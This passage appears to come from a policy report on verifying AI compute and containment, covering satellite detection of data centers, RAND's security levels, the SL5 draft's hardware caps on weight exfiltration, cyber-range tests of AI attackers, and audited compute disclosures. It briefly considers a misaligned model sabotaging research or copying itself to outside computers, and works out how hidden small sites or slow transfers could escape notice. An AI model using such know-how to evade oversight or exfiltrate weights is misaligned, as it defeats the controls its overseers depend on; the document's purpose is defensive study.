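Undeclared use is harder to detect from images, because a data center can change tenants without any change to its roof. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI assumes SpaceXAI had been using until then. The researchers knew about this change because the companies announced it, but many such arrangements are secret. Images also don't show what a tenant runs or whether anyone keeps records of it.

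A shutdown might leave some visible trace. Epoch AI concluded that buildings at Horinger were operating partly because spinning fans left colored smears in the images. Other signs were condensed water vapor above the cooling towers and cars parked outside. If these signs disappeared, that would be some evidence that the site had stopped. However, Epoch AI had only seven high-resolution images of Horinger, and when it updated its page in November, the newest was from August. That is far too few to time a shutdown meant to take minutes, and no image would show who had the authority to order it. Where images show backup generators, cutting the grid connection might not be enough to shut the site down.

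Heat-sensing satellites may help distinguish working buildings from idle ones. HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, has a resolution of up to 3.5 meters, which the Federation of American Scientists expects to be enough to show useful heat signatures from data centers. Those signatures wouldn't identify the tenant or the workload.

### Small sites that only serve models

Serving a model is much easier to hide than a large training run, because copies of the model can be spread over many small sites. Serving also uses a large share of developers' compute. OpenAI, for example, split its compute roughly evenly between serving and research in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Much of that serving surely happens in big data centers, but it could be moved to smaller sites.

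A site with 10 megawatts of IT power could run about 66 racks of the kind that holds 72 Nvidia GPUs, or 12,000 H100-equivalents. At the ratio of chillers to power seen at Colossus 2 in September 2025, it would need six chillers, which would look unremarkable on the roof of a hospital or a large office block. The operator could use an existing building, so there might be no cleared land, new substation or local news story.

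The database mostly limits its American sites to those that will reach about 100 megawatts of IT power, so the researchers aren't systematically looking for one this small. Lowering the threshold would not help much, because they start with a lead about a particular site. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that images alone could reveal even very large data centers at previously unknown locations. Some larger buildings are also hard to assess from outside. Amazon's standard design has no obvious external fans but can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips, though Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

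Overlooking small sites has little effect on the estimate of the world total, because that estimate comes from chip sales and includes their chips wherever they are. It would take more than 120 sites of 10 megawatts each to match Colossus 2. Small sites matter more for containment, because a single one could serve a stolen model to many users without any change appearing on the map.

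## Security standards, and the evidence on whether data centers meet them

Evidence about the protection inside a data center comes from security standards, statements by companies and experts, and attempts to break in. There is much less of it than there is about a site's size, and nearly all of it concerns companies or designs rather than particular buildings.

### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) provides the usual scale for this protection. It defines each level by the attackers a system should be able to stop, and lists the minimum measures such a system would probably need. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

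| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack indiscriminately | multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, malicious employees | restricted software for all work with the weights, two independent layers of security |
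| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | hardware limits on output rate, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | a completely isolated network for stored weights, eight independent layers |

None of these levels guarantees that an attack will fail. Systems at the first four levels can "likely" stop their attackers, while an SL5 system only has to be one that "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. Attackers can also try repeatedly. According to RAND, the leading states can carry out more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 should stop. If 100 independent attempts each had a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 63 percent.

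The levels also cover only the theft of weights, not sabotage of a training run or misuse by paying customers. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes five separate levels for the techniques and design knowledge behind a model. This knowledge is harder to protect than weights because someone can pass it on in a short conversation. A data center could keep its weights safe while the know-how for making similar ones leaked from the developer's offices.

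### How RAND derived the levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies. The researchers divided attackers' operations into five classes by their resources and capabilities, then listed 38 ways to steal model weights, ranging from guessing passwords to bribing employees and seizing the building by military force. They included an attack if they found evidence of real-world use, if several experts said it had been used secretly, or if most of the experts who commented thought it was likely to emerge.

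Next, the experts rated the feasibility of each attack from 1 (low) to 5 (high) for each class of attacker. The scores assume that the target is an average technology company with only SL1 protections. A defense goes into the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for the attack it is meant to stop. If an attack scored 1 for amateurs, opportunistic professionals and criminal syndicates, but 3 for leading state groups, the defenses against it would first appear at SL4. Eight of the 38 attacks roughly fit this pattern, as only the two strongest classes are likely to manage them. Finally, the researchers adjusted the lists in several rounds with the experts, partly to provide backup in case some defenses failed.

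The scores are rough impressions of expert opinion, and the experts agreed much less about the higher levels. They largely accepted the lists for SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3. On SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some insisted that a developer must limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable. Two competent assessors would probably agree on whether a site deserved SL2 but could easily disagree about SL4.

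RAND describes the lists as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. No organization seems to certify data centers at any of the five levels yet, so a claim to have reached one usually rests on someone's own interpretation of the report.

### The SL5 Standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to turn one of the levels into requirements. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project that works with security staff from AI companies, data center operators and government. The preliminary draft, version 0.1, came out in March 2026 with 43 requirements, and the June 4 update (SL5 Task Force, 2026) has the same number.

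The draft assumes an attacker comparable to an operation of 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The defender is typically a company close to fully automating its AI research. By then, a model may be worth more for the research it does inside the company than for the revenue it brings in from customers, so the company could afford to keep it off the internet. The draft's measures cover the research software and the model's inputs and outputs as well as the weights. The draft also notes that a misaligned model might sabotage research or copy itself to outside computers, but it leaves measures specific to that danger for later versions.

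Everything runs on a network with no outside connections. The network may join several sites, as long as traffic between them passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one device doesn't expose the traffic. Systems that need direct access to the model weights, such as those for training or answering requests, run in smaller isolated areas of the network called weight enclaves. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run in an enclave, and nobody may write code there interactively. Models can run research experiments in confined environments elsewhere on the network, where the rules are looser.

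### Limiting how fast data can leave

The most distinctive requirement is a physical cap on the rate at which data can leave an enclave. The cap relies on model weights being very large. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the AI policy institute IAPS, points out that nobody can memorize a file of several terabytes or describe it over the telephone, and that such a file is harder to copy unnoticed than most secrets. If hardware enforces the cap, even a thief who has taken over every computer in the enclave can't extract the weights faster than the cap allows.

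The waiting time is the file size divided by the permitted rate. The draft doesn't set a rate, so the rates in the table below are illustrative. The table assumes a 2-terabyte model (16 trillion bits) and four bytes of text per token.

| Permitted rate | Time to copy the weights | Text the link could carry |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 310 million tokens per second |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 31 million tokens per second |
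| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 310,000 tokens per second |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 31,000 tokens per second |

A thief who used all of a 1 megabit per second link would block legitimate traffic, and somebody would surely notice. Using only 5 percent of the link would be less conspicuous but would take ten years. Compressing the file by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 would cut the time to a quarter, probably with some loss of quality. A slow transfer helps defenders only if they detect the theft before it finishes, and RAND found that most intrusions by advanced groups last for years before anyone discovers them.

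The drawback is that useful output has to leave through the same link. A public service sending 50 tokens per second to each of a million users at once would need 1.6 gigabits per second, enough to copy the weights in under three hours. Even the case that Thiergart and colleagues designed the standard for could be difficult. If 100,000 copies of a model were doing research at the same speed, their output would need 160 megabits per second, enough to copy the weights in 28 hours. The draft suggests removing the model's intermediate reasoning before its output leaves the enclave, or moving the systems that need the most data inside. If removing the reasoning cut the output by 90 percent, copying the weights would take about 12 days.

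RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits in 2024. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very costly. The arithmetic suggests that both sides could be right about different sites, because a cap works well where a few researchers use a very large model but badly where the model serves the public.

It could also prevent developers from training one model across several sites. Each enclave must fit in a single facility, and anything too large for the capped link has to travel on encrypted disks. In distributed training, the sites continually exchange updates to the weights. Thiergart and colleagues suggest carrying updates between sites by disk once a day, but call the idea speculative. Some companies are building for multi-site training. Microsoft, for instance, is connecting data centers with dedicated fiber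 so that they can train a model together in nearly real time.

### Buildings, chips and staff

The building rules come from the standards for rooms where American intelligence agencies handle secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken barrier, generally without windows. Wireless devices are forbidden, and people enter through a small chamber with two doors that can't both be open at once. Electronic equipment gives off faint signals that a spy can sometimes decode, so racks that process protected models need shielding that cuts the power of these signals by a factor of 10 billion (100 decibels).

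An intelligence agency would have an official accredit such a room, but the draft lets the company's own chief security officer or site security manager do so. Thiergart and colleagues list whether this provides meaningful assurance as an open question. Until they settle it, an SL5 claim based on the draft would depend almost entirely on the company's own assessment.

The chip requirements are harder to meet. Each AI chip must protect its memory from the server it is plugged into, encrypt its traffic with other chips, resist physical tampering, run only signed code, and prove remotely its identity and what software it is running (attestation). Nvidia's Blackwell chips fall short because part of this protection depends on the server's main processor, and because commercial chip makers don't design against physical attacks. These features take years to develop, and designers have to include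 them before manufacturing starts. On a strict reading, almost none of the chips now installed could count toward SL5, however secure the building is.

Staff rules depend on how much access a person has. Only people in the highest of five clearance categories, who are rechecked every 13 months, may enter the protected area unescorted, and two authorized people must always be present. Because private companies can't investigate people as thoroughly as a government can, the draft leaves open whether SL5 is possible without government help. Hostile material hidden in training data is also an unsolved problem. All outside data must be held in a separate area for screening, but nobody has a screening method that is reliable against a sophisticated attacker.

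The Task Force wants AI companies to be able to choose SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and activate it within six months of deciding to. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page by its host organization, the Institute for Security and Technology, gives three to six months. Companies can switch that quickly only if the building, the chips and the vetted staff are already in place. The March draft concentrates on these because they take a long time to prepare. It leaves most other necessary measures to existing government standards, so a site could meet all 43 of the draft's requirements and still not be at SL5.

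Even this schedule may be too slow. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and Amodei's remark in January 2026 that AI might be only one or two years from building its own successors. If those forecasts are right, SL5 could be needed before the first SL5 facilities exist.

Sites that only run finished models may reach SL5 sooner. RAND judged SL5 impossible in 2024, but it now considers such sites buildable. Its August 2026 design divides the system into strictly separate parts, connects them with hardware that lets data pass in only one direction, and uses mathematical proofs to check critical components. It also requires fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access. Because of these restrictions, RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, which need only a small fraction of the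 compute used to serve the public.

### What other standards cover

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) is the nearest thing to official American guidance. It is a draft, SP 800-239, that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released for comment on July 27, 2026. It covers the "computing environment", which it divides into zones for computing, storage, access and management. It compares AI data centers with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance, and looks for dangers that are new or worse. One danger comes from the small controllers that let administrators restart and update servers remotely. These work independently of the operating system, so an intruder who takes one over can get around many ordinary defenses.

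The draft leaves the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to a separate effort. It discusses some threats from suppliers and insiders, but it excludes about half of what RAND's levels depend on. Its recommendations are also general, such as keeping better logs, checking every request for access and requiring human approval for critical actions. It has no security levels or pass mark, because Guo and Tomlinson meant it as groundwork for later guidelines, so no data center could meaningfully claim to comply with it.

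More specific documents may be coming. The agenda of a July workshop at NIST (2026) lists one talk on a "RAND SL3 Standard" and another on a framework for an AI data center security standard. SL3 would be a sensible place to start because RAND's experts mostly agreed on what it should contain.

Guo and Tomlinson write that established standards specific to AI data centers are lacking, and IAPS reached the same conclusion after consulting 21 experts. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* reports a partial exception: ETSI, a European standards body, has published requirements for the platforms that host AI applications. These cover functions, components and interfaces that protect models and data. They apply to the computing platform, so they don't amount to a rating of the whole site.

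Data centers have plenty of ordinary security certificates. In *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, examines how well the common standards fit a data center where one company trains frontier models on machines it owns. These standards include ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and SOC 2, a widely used type of security audit. The Foundation concludes that they work well for the environments they were designed for, which did not include AI training.

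One gap is that ordinary security focuses on data entering and leaving the building, while most of the traffic in a training cluster is between chips. That traffic moves at speeds that make inspection impractical, and the networks that carry it often have no point where it could be inspected. Existing standards also don't adequately cover access to the systems that hold checkpoints, which are portable copies of a partly trained model that developers save so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. The Foundation also found too little attention to firmware and to leaked electronic signals, and no shared vocabulary for incidents such as the theft of weights.

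A company could therefore pass a SOC 2 audit while its checkpoints were poorly protected, so passing is little evidence of how hard the model is to steal. Until a dedicated standard exists, the Foundation recommends starting from NIST's controls for high-impact systems and adding requirements for AI equipment. Thiergart and colleagues built the SL5 draft the same way.

### What developers and experts report

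Leading developers publish frameworks in which they promise stronger security for more capable models. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) found in the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* that these frameworks are hard to compare. Those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft rely on a mix of standards, including NIST's general catalog of controls, SOC 2 and RAND's security levels. They also differ in how they test models, when they require extra security and which measures they then require. Other companies disclosed less or doubted that the danger justified such measures. The commitments aren't legally binding, and competition gives companies a reason to skimp on security.

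Developers have sometimes reported acting on their promises. Anthropic raised its protections in May 2025 after it could no longer rule out that a model might help someone make biological weapons. Google reported in the model card published with a Gemini model that it had strengthened its security when the model approached a threshold for help with cyberattacks. Such statements explain why a company added protection, but they are weak evidence that the protection works, because the company wrote them and outsiders can't check most of the details.

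A company's admission that it fell short of a standard deserves more weight than a claim that it met one, because the company has little reason to invent a shortfall. Anthropic's delay in November and OpenAI's shortage of suitable environments in August suggest that leading developers can fall behind their own requirements. But neither company's requirements correspond clearly to a RAND level.

Mitch and colleagues interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025. They asked which measures were hardest to adopt and how the government could help, but did not rate anyone's security. Overall, they judged that security practice is probably uneven across the industry. The study is also nearly two years old, which is a long time in this field.

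Other experts have offered broad limits on current security. The Institute for Security and Technology says that current best practice doesn't reach SL5 and probably won't before AI research becomes automated. RAND wrote in July 2026 that its lower-level measures for protecting algorithmic insights resemble practices that most frontier developers "might already be implementing", and its experts made a similar remark about model weights in 2024. SL2 with parts of SL3 is the guess that best fits these comments, but they don't support a figure for any particular data center, let alone a percentage of the world's compute.

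### Sites abroad

RAND's analysis mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal model weights secretly. A site is much harder to protect from the government of the country it is in. Police or soldiers could enter the building, and local employees could find it hard to refuse an official's demands. RAND warns that weights are significantly less secure in countries whose intelligence services have a history of physical or cyber operations within their own borders.

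The SL5 draft also relies on American institutions. Its building rules come from U.S. intelligence agencies, its background checks are modeled on a U.S. government form, and some of its fallback options need help from the U.S. government. The draft does not yet specify how to screen people who aren't U.S. citizens or who work at offices abroad. Privacy law could limit the monitoring of staff even within the United States, and the draft lists California and Illinois as difficult cases.

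Two buildings with the same design, one in Texas and one in the United Arab Emirates, might therefore deserve different ratings for the same American developer. They could be equally secure against a third country's spies, but the one in the UAE could be less secure against the Emirati government. Anyone rating a site abroad needs to specify whether the rating covers attacks by the host government, but a company that depends on that government's goodwill may be reluctant to publish this.

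### Attack tests

The most direct evidence would come from skilled people trying to steal the weights from a working data center. RAND calls for increasingly serious tests: an outside review at SL2, an elite outside team with access to the system's design and code at SL3, and dedicated attempts to extract the weights at SL4. The SL5 draft also requires tests of whether data can get out, though each company decides how often to run them. Published results from such tests at frontier AI sites are hard to find, presumably because a list of weaknesses would help attackers.

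The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, publishes results from a different kind of test, in which AI models attack simulated company networks called cyber ranges. AISI says experts build each range from computers, services and weaknesses that an attacker must work through in sequence. The model starts with some access to the network. The ranges have generally lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and the model is not penalized for setting off an alert.

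The Decoder reports that a new Claude Mythos model from Anthropic was the first to complete all the cyberattack simulations AISI had at the time (*New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*).

The result suggests that AI can now work its way through a network that has unrepaired weaknesses and nobody watching it. It doesn't show that the model could steal weights from a well-run data center, because the ranges have weaknesses built into them and nobody is defending them. A simulated company network is also quite different from an isolated enclave with a cap on outgoing data.

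Tests on real products also show rapid improvement, but with clearer limits. The security firm Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 39 percent of hard challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the "elite" category. If elite challenges resemble the work of the best state hackers, sites built to withstand those hackers may still have some margin against AI working alone. State hackers who use AI are a greater danger, and neither test measured what they can do.

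### Why a rating weakens over time

RAND defines its security levels by the attackers a data center can likely stop, so a data center can drop a level without changing. Suppose a site passes a thorough test in January and earns an SL3 rating, meaning it can likely stop a criminal syndicate. If by December the syndicate can rent an AI model that finds flaws only a state agency could have found before, the site may no longer meet the definition, even though it would still have every measure on RAND's 2024 SL3 list.

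Attackers' tools are improving quickly. AISI estimates the length of cybersecurity tasks that AI models can complete on their own, measured by how long a human expert would need. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, which is nearly sixfold growth in a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" the faster trend, according to The Decoder, though AISI couldn't tell whether that was a new trend or a single jump.

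Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws first. This works best for software, which a company can update in hours. A flaw in a chip may remain until somebody replaces the chip, and firmware flaws can also be slow to fix across hundreds of thousands of devices. Defenders must also find nearly all the serious flaws, because an attacker may need only one.

Physical limits should remain effective for longer than software defenses as hacking improves. Better hacking doesn't shorten the time it takes to send 2 terabytes over a link capped at 1 megabit per second, as long as the cap is in hardware that an intruder can't reconfigure. A network with no outside connection also remains difficult to attack remotely, whereas a firewall's protection depends on its software. This is a good argument for the SL5 draft's emphasis on physical limits, despite their cost. These limits don't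 help much against people who have legitimate access, and Guo and Tomlinson point out that AI agents working inside a data center are now insiders too.

A rating should include the date of the last test, what the testers were allowed to do and which AI models they used. If an SL3 rating is based on a test with GPT-5.6 Sol, the test would need repeating now that GPT-6 Astra exists, even if the data center hasn't changed.

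## Company records checked by outside auditors

Attack tests can show how hard a data center is to break into, but not how its chips have been used. The company using the chips is best placed to know that, because its software assigns each job to particular machines. To find out, an outsider needs good records from the company and some reason to believe them.

The most detailed plan for auditing company records is the verified compute allocation disclosure, the regular audited report that Lifland considers necessary for almost any attempt to slow AI down. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company would produce one. The paper is an early draft, and in the blog version Larsen and Dean (2026) write that they published quickly because the matter is urgent and that they are "not very confident in any given detail". No AI company appears to have issued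 such a disclosure yet.

### From a single job to a published share

The company starts by logging every workload in a database, using GPU-hours as the unit. One GPU-hour is one chip in use for one hour, so 1,000 chips running for a day use 24,000 GPU-hours. Each entry gives the chip type, the time window and details that depend on the kind of work.

| Workload | Other details in the log |
|---|---|
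| Research and development | owner, code and data sets, the AI agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents it started |
| Answering customers | account, model, number of tokens, transcript, whether the output feeds into training |
| Running models inside the company | the same details, plus any AI research jobs launched |
| Monitoring | owner, model, number of tokens, transcript, the workloads it watches |

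Next, the company converts the GPU-hours into one unit, such as H100-equivalents. In one of Dean and Larsen's sample entries, a research job used 96,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 processors. Each processor counts as about two and a half H100s, so the job used 240,000 H100-equivalent hours, or roughly 700 H100-equivalents running for two weeks. The log records hours of use rather than the amount of calculation done, so it doesn't show how efficiently a job used the processors.

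The company then sorts the workloads into categories, partly with AI and partly by hand. It also estimates how much of its hardware was idle, which covers spares, broken machines and new racks not yet in use.

Finally, the company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor verifies them. The report would explain the method, give the chip conversion ratios, list any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve and estimate the error. Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with invented figures. Their second set shows the allocation after a company has moved compute away from making its models more capable.

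| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Answers to customers that feed back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other answers to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The original labels include the 2 percent in the 19 percent, but the shares add up to 100 only if the two are counted separately. The 1 percent in the last column comes from Dean and Larsen's total of 20 percent for everything that improves capabilities.

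They want companies to make this kind of shift, and the disclosures are meant to show competitors and the public that a company has done it. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap on capabilities compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year.

### Deciding what counts as capabilities research

Dean and Larsen count any work that makes models more capable as capabilities research, even if it also makes them safer. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, training stronger models, and running models in-house to help with any of these. They admit they can't define the boundary precisely, but they think its exact position matters little as long as nothing outside it greatly improves capabilities.

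This is a sensible way to deal with ambiguous projects, because a company would have to argue that a project has almost no effect on capabilities, which is harder than arguing that it has some safety benefit. The drawback is that safety research that also improves capabilities would count toward the same cap as training runs, so a company might do less of it.

An earlier plan avoids most of this sorting. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes requiring companies to use a minimum share of their compute for safety research and publish the code and results. A company that used this compute to improve its models would supply all the compute but share the benefit with its competitors. The minimum might start at 5 percent, low enough that little would be lost if all of it went to capabilities, and rise to 25 percent if the arrangement worked. However,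 companies would keep their best production code out of research they had to publish, which could make the research less relevant to their actual models. Auditors could approve some redactions, but they would then still have to judge individual projects.

The November plan would make less information public. Each disclosure would describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classified as not improving capabilities, chosen in proportion to the compute they used. If a tenth of the compute in that category were misclassified, a sample of 30 would have about a 4 percent chance of missing all of it. If only a fiftieth were misclassified, the chance would be about 55 percent, though the chance of missing it every time would fall quickly with a new sample every two weeks. Readers would also have to recognize a misclassified project from a short description written by the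 company.

### What the auditor has to check

The two tasks that Lifland gives the auditor, checking the visible compute and ruling out any hidden compute, call for quite different evidence.

Auditors would check the visible compute mostly by comparing records. They could pick entries from the log and look at the code that ran, ask the owner about the job, or see whether the tokens a customer paid for match the chip time recorded. AI Futures Project thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be enough, if backed by legal protection for them and harsh penalties for companies, but it would prefer auditors who can look around inside the company as freely as a privileged employee.

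An auditor can't use the log to find missing compute, because the log includes only what someone entered. The auditor needs a list of the hardware from another source, such as purchase orders, leases or electricity bills. Outside estimates are too rough for this purpose. Epoch AI's range for OpenAI is so wide that a disclosure could omit several hundred thousand H100-equivalents and still fall within it.

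Cloud providers could supply much better evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, so in most cases another company has recorded how many chips it supplied and for how long, and has a commercial reason to bill for all of them. An auditor who could see both sets of records would find most accidental omissions. Google is harder to check this way because it designs many of its own chips and runs them in its own buildings, so for much of its compute there is no bill from a cloud provider to compare.

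A complete hardware list still leaves out work done elsewhere. A developer can benefit from research or training data that another company produced on its own machines. Dean and Larsen worry especially about outside compute and misclassification, because a company under pressure to improve its figures can end up doing either without anyone explicitly lying. They recommend that each disclosure state explicitly that the company is doing neither. Executives could still lie, and staff could hide things from executives, but a false statement is easier to punish than an omission. Dean and Larsen also expect that chief executives and boards would check their own companies more carefully before signing such a statement.

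The scope of each company's disclosure also needs to be defined. If OpenAI leaves out the machines Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models, and Microsoft publishes nothing, no report will include those machines, even though nobody has tried to hide them.

### An error of about 6 percent

Dean and Larsen don't think that logging, sorting and publishing would be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even under that pressure. This figure is an estimate based on reasoning rather than testing, because nobody has run the system. It also assumes that companies give auditors the access these measures require.

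Whether a 6 percent error would be acceptable depends on what it is a percentage of. If it means 6 percent of a company's total compute, the error for OpenAI at the end of 2025 would have been about 104,000 H100-equivalents, using Epoch AI's median estimate. That is slightly more than the 100,000 that xAI probably used to train Grok 4. An auditor could therefore be within the stated error and still miss about as much hardware as a frontier training run uses.

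The same error of 6 percentage points matters more under tighter rules. If a company openly spends 64 percent of its compute on capabilities, it makes little difference whether the true share is 58 or 70 percent. But under a cap of 15 percent, a company that reports 15 percent could actually be using 21 percent, which is 40 percent more compute than the cap allows. If the error were instead 6 percent of the reported share, it would be less than one percentage point, and the cap would be much easier to enforce.

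Errors of this size can arise without cheating. Suppose a company does its capabilities research on Nvidia chips worth 600,000 H100-equivalents and everything else on Google chips that it counts as another 400,000. It reports a research share of 60 percent. If the correct conversion ratio for the Google chips is 25 percent higher, the total is 1.1 million and the research share falls to 54.5 percent. Chips differ in which calculations they do well, so experts could reasonably disagree by that much. Publishing the ratios, as Dean and Larsen propose, at least lets readers recalculate the share.

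Accountants settle this kind of problem with shared conventions, but AI has few of them. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) covers the narrower task of adding up the compute behind a single AI project. It reports that there is no standard method for deciding which activities to include, and that the only openly available guidelines came from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large technology companies. Disclosing compute for a whole company avoids some of these disputes, because nobody has to decide which experiments belonged to which model. But an error estimate would still mean little unless two competent auditors could get nearly the same answer from the same records.

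The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of compute and its division between training and inference among the things that inspectors could verify now or in the near future. It also notes that audits by people require some access and trust. Software that makes records hard to falsify, and checks by the hardware itself, could reduce the trust needed.

### The monitored share

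The most useful number in an audit for counting containment capacity is the share of the company's hardware that has records the auditor could check. The example disclosure omits it. This monitored share doesn't depend on how the company splits its compute between research and customers. A company could devote 64 percent of its compute to capabilities research and still have all of it monitored.

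Auditors can't use logs to tell an idle chip from one running unrecorded work, because neither produces log entries. Chips reported as idle should therefore count as monitored only if there is other evidence that they were idle.

Auditing records is also quite a weak form of monitoring. An auditor who reads the log two weeks later can find out that a job broke the rules but can't interrupt it. OpenAI's new detectors, by contrast, monitor a model while it is running. A figure for monitored compute should count hardware that is monitored live separately from hardware with records that auditors can inspect afterwards.

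The proposed log contains almost nothing about security. It has no field for the site where a job ran, so an auditor couldn't tell whether a model's weights were in a building that meets SL3 or one that barely meets SL1. Adding the site to each entry would be simple. Most entries for running a model already name it, so the auditor could then list every building where a particular model had run and find the least secure one.

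The records would help a little with shutdown. Research entries show which AI agent started a job and which further jobs it started, so if an agent misbehaved, staff could trace everything it had set running. Staff would then know what to stop, but the records are no evidence that they could stop it quickly or would have the authority to.

### Customers' data and trade secrets

The published shares contain no personal information, so the privacy risk comes from the database and the people who can read it. The most sensitive part is the transcripts of what customers typed. Some business customers have zero-data-retention contracts, under which the AI company does not keep their prompts or the answers, so Dean and Larsen's log stores no transcripts for them.

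An auditor could still see the accounts of customers with zero retention, the models they used, the number of tokens and the chip time. That should be enough to tell whether the compute is plausible for the number of tokens, but not what the tokens were for. A law firm and an AI research contractor might have very similar entries, so the auditor couldn't rule out that an outside customer was doing AI research on the developer's behalf. As more customers ask for zero retention, often for good reasons, auditors will be unable to tell the purpose of more of the usage.

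Even the published figures could reveal trade secrets. If the share for capabilities research rose from 60 to 70 percent between two reports, competitors might guess that a large training run had begun. Longer reporting periods would make such guesses harder, but they would also delay the discovery of a violation. The full log reveals much more because it names code and data sets.

Giving auditors the same access as a privileged employee would make a company somewhat less secure, because they would learn plenty of know-how that is easy to pass on. At an SL5 site, they would also need the highest clearance to work unescorted. The obvious compromise is for a few vetted auditors to work on the company's premises and take away only their conclusions. The public would then have to trust the auditors, since it couldn't see the evidence.

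### Who chooses and pays the auditor

That trust would be easier to justify if companies did not choose their own assessors. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), AI safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by outside assessors they chose. The Federation proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit assessors, fund them and protect their independence.

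The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows why it matters who pays for outside investigations. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used $400,000 worth of tokens in its investigation. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that the work ran on credits that OpenAI had paid for. A small nonprofit could hardly have afforded it otherwise, and a company that pays for one investigation can presumably decline to pay for the next. The funding doesn't show that METR's findings were biased.

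Commercial auditors also want rules. A technology auditor argues in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) that a credible market would stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so strict accreditation rules would probably bring it business. The argument about undercutting is still sound, because a company that can use any auditor has good reason to hire a cheap and undemanding one.

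Publishing more information is a poor substitute for an audit. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury tried to verify 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 AI developers, using only the information released with each claim. Only about 13 claims (21 percent) were directly verifiable. The study is a small proof of concept with its own scoring system, and it covered claims about models, not hardware. A compute disclosure would be at least as hard for outsiders to verify, because the evidence consists of private logs.

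Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. This should affect compute audits less than tests of a model's abilities, because a GPU-hour is the same unit however capable the model is. Sorting workloads will get harder, though, as AI agents start more of the research jobs and people can explain fewer of them.

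### Audit duties as of December 2026

Leading American developers have promised to hire auditors, but not to account for their compute. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

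*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the accord's first deadlines, which the White House published on December 3. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have convened an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for completing any of their work.

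The planned controls concern how models behave. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as wanting to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". None of the dated commitments mentions an inventory of chips or a record of workloads. An auditor checking such controls might well need to know where a model is running. The standards due in January could therefore still lead to better compute records, although the companies will write those standards for themselves.

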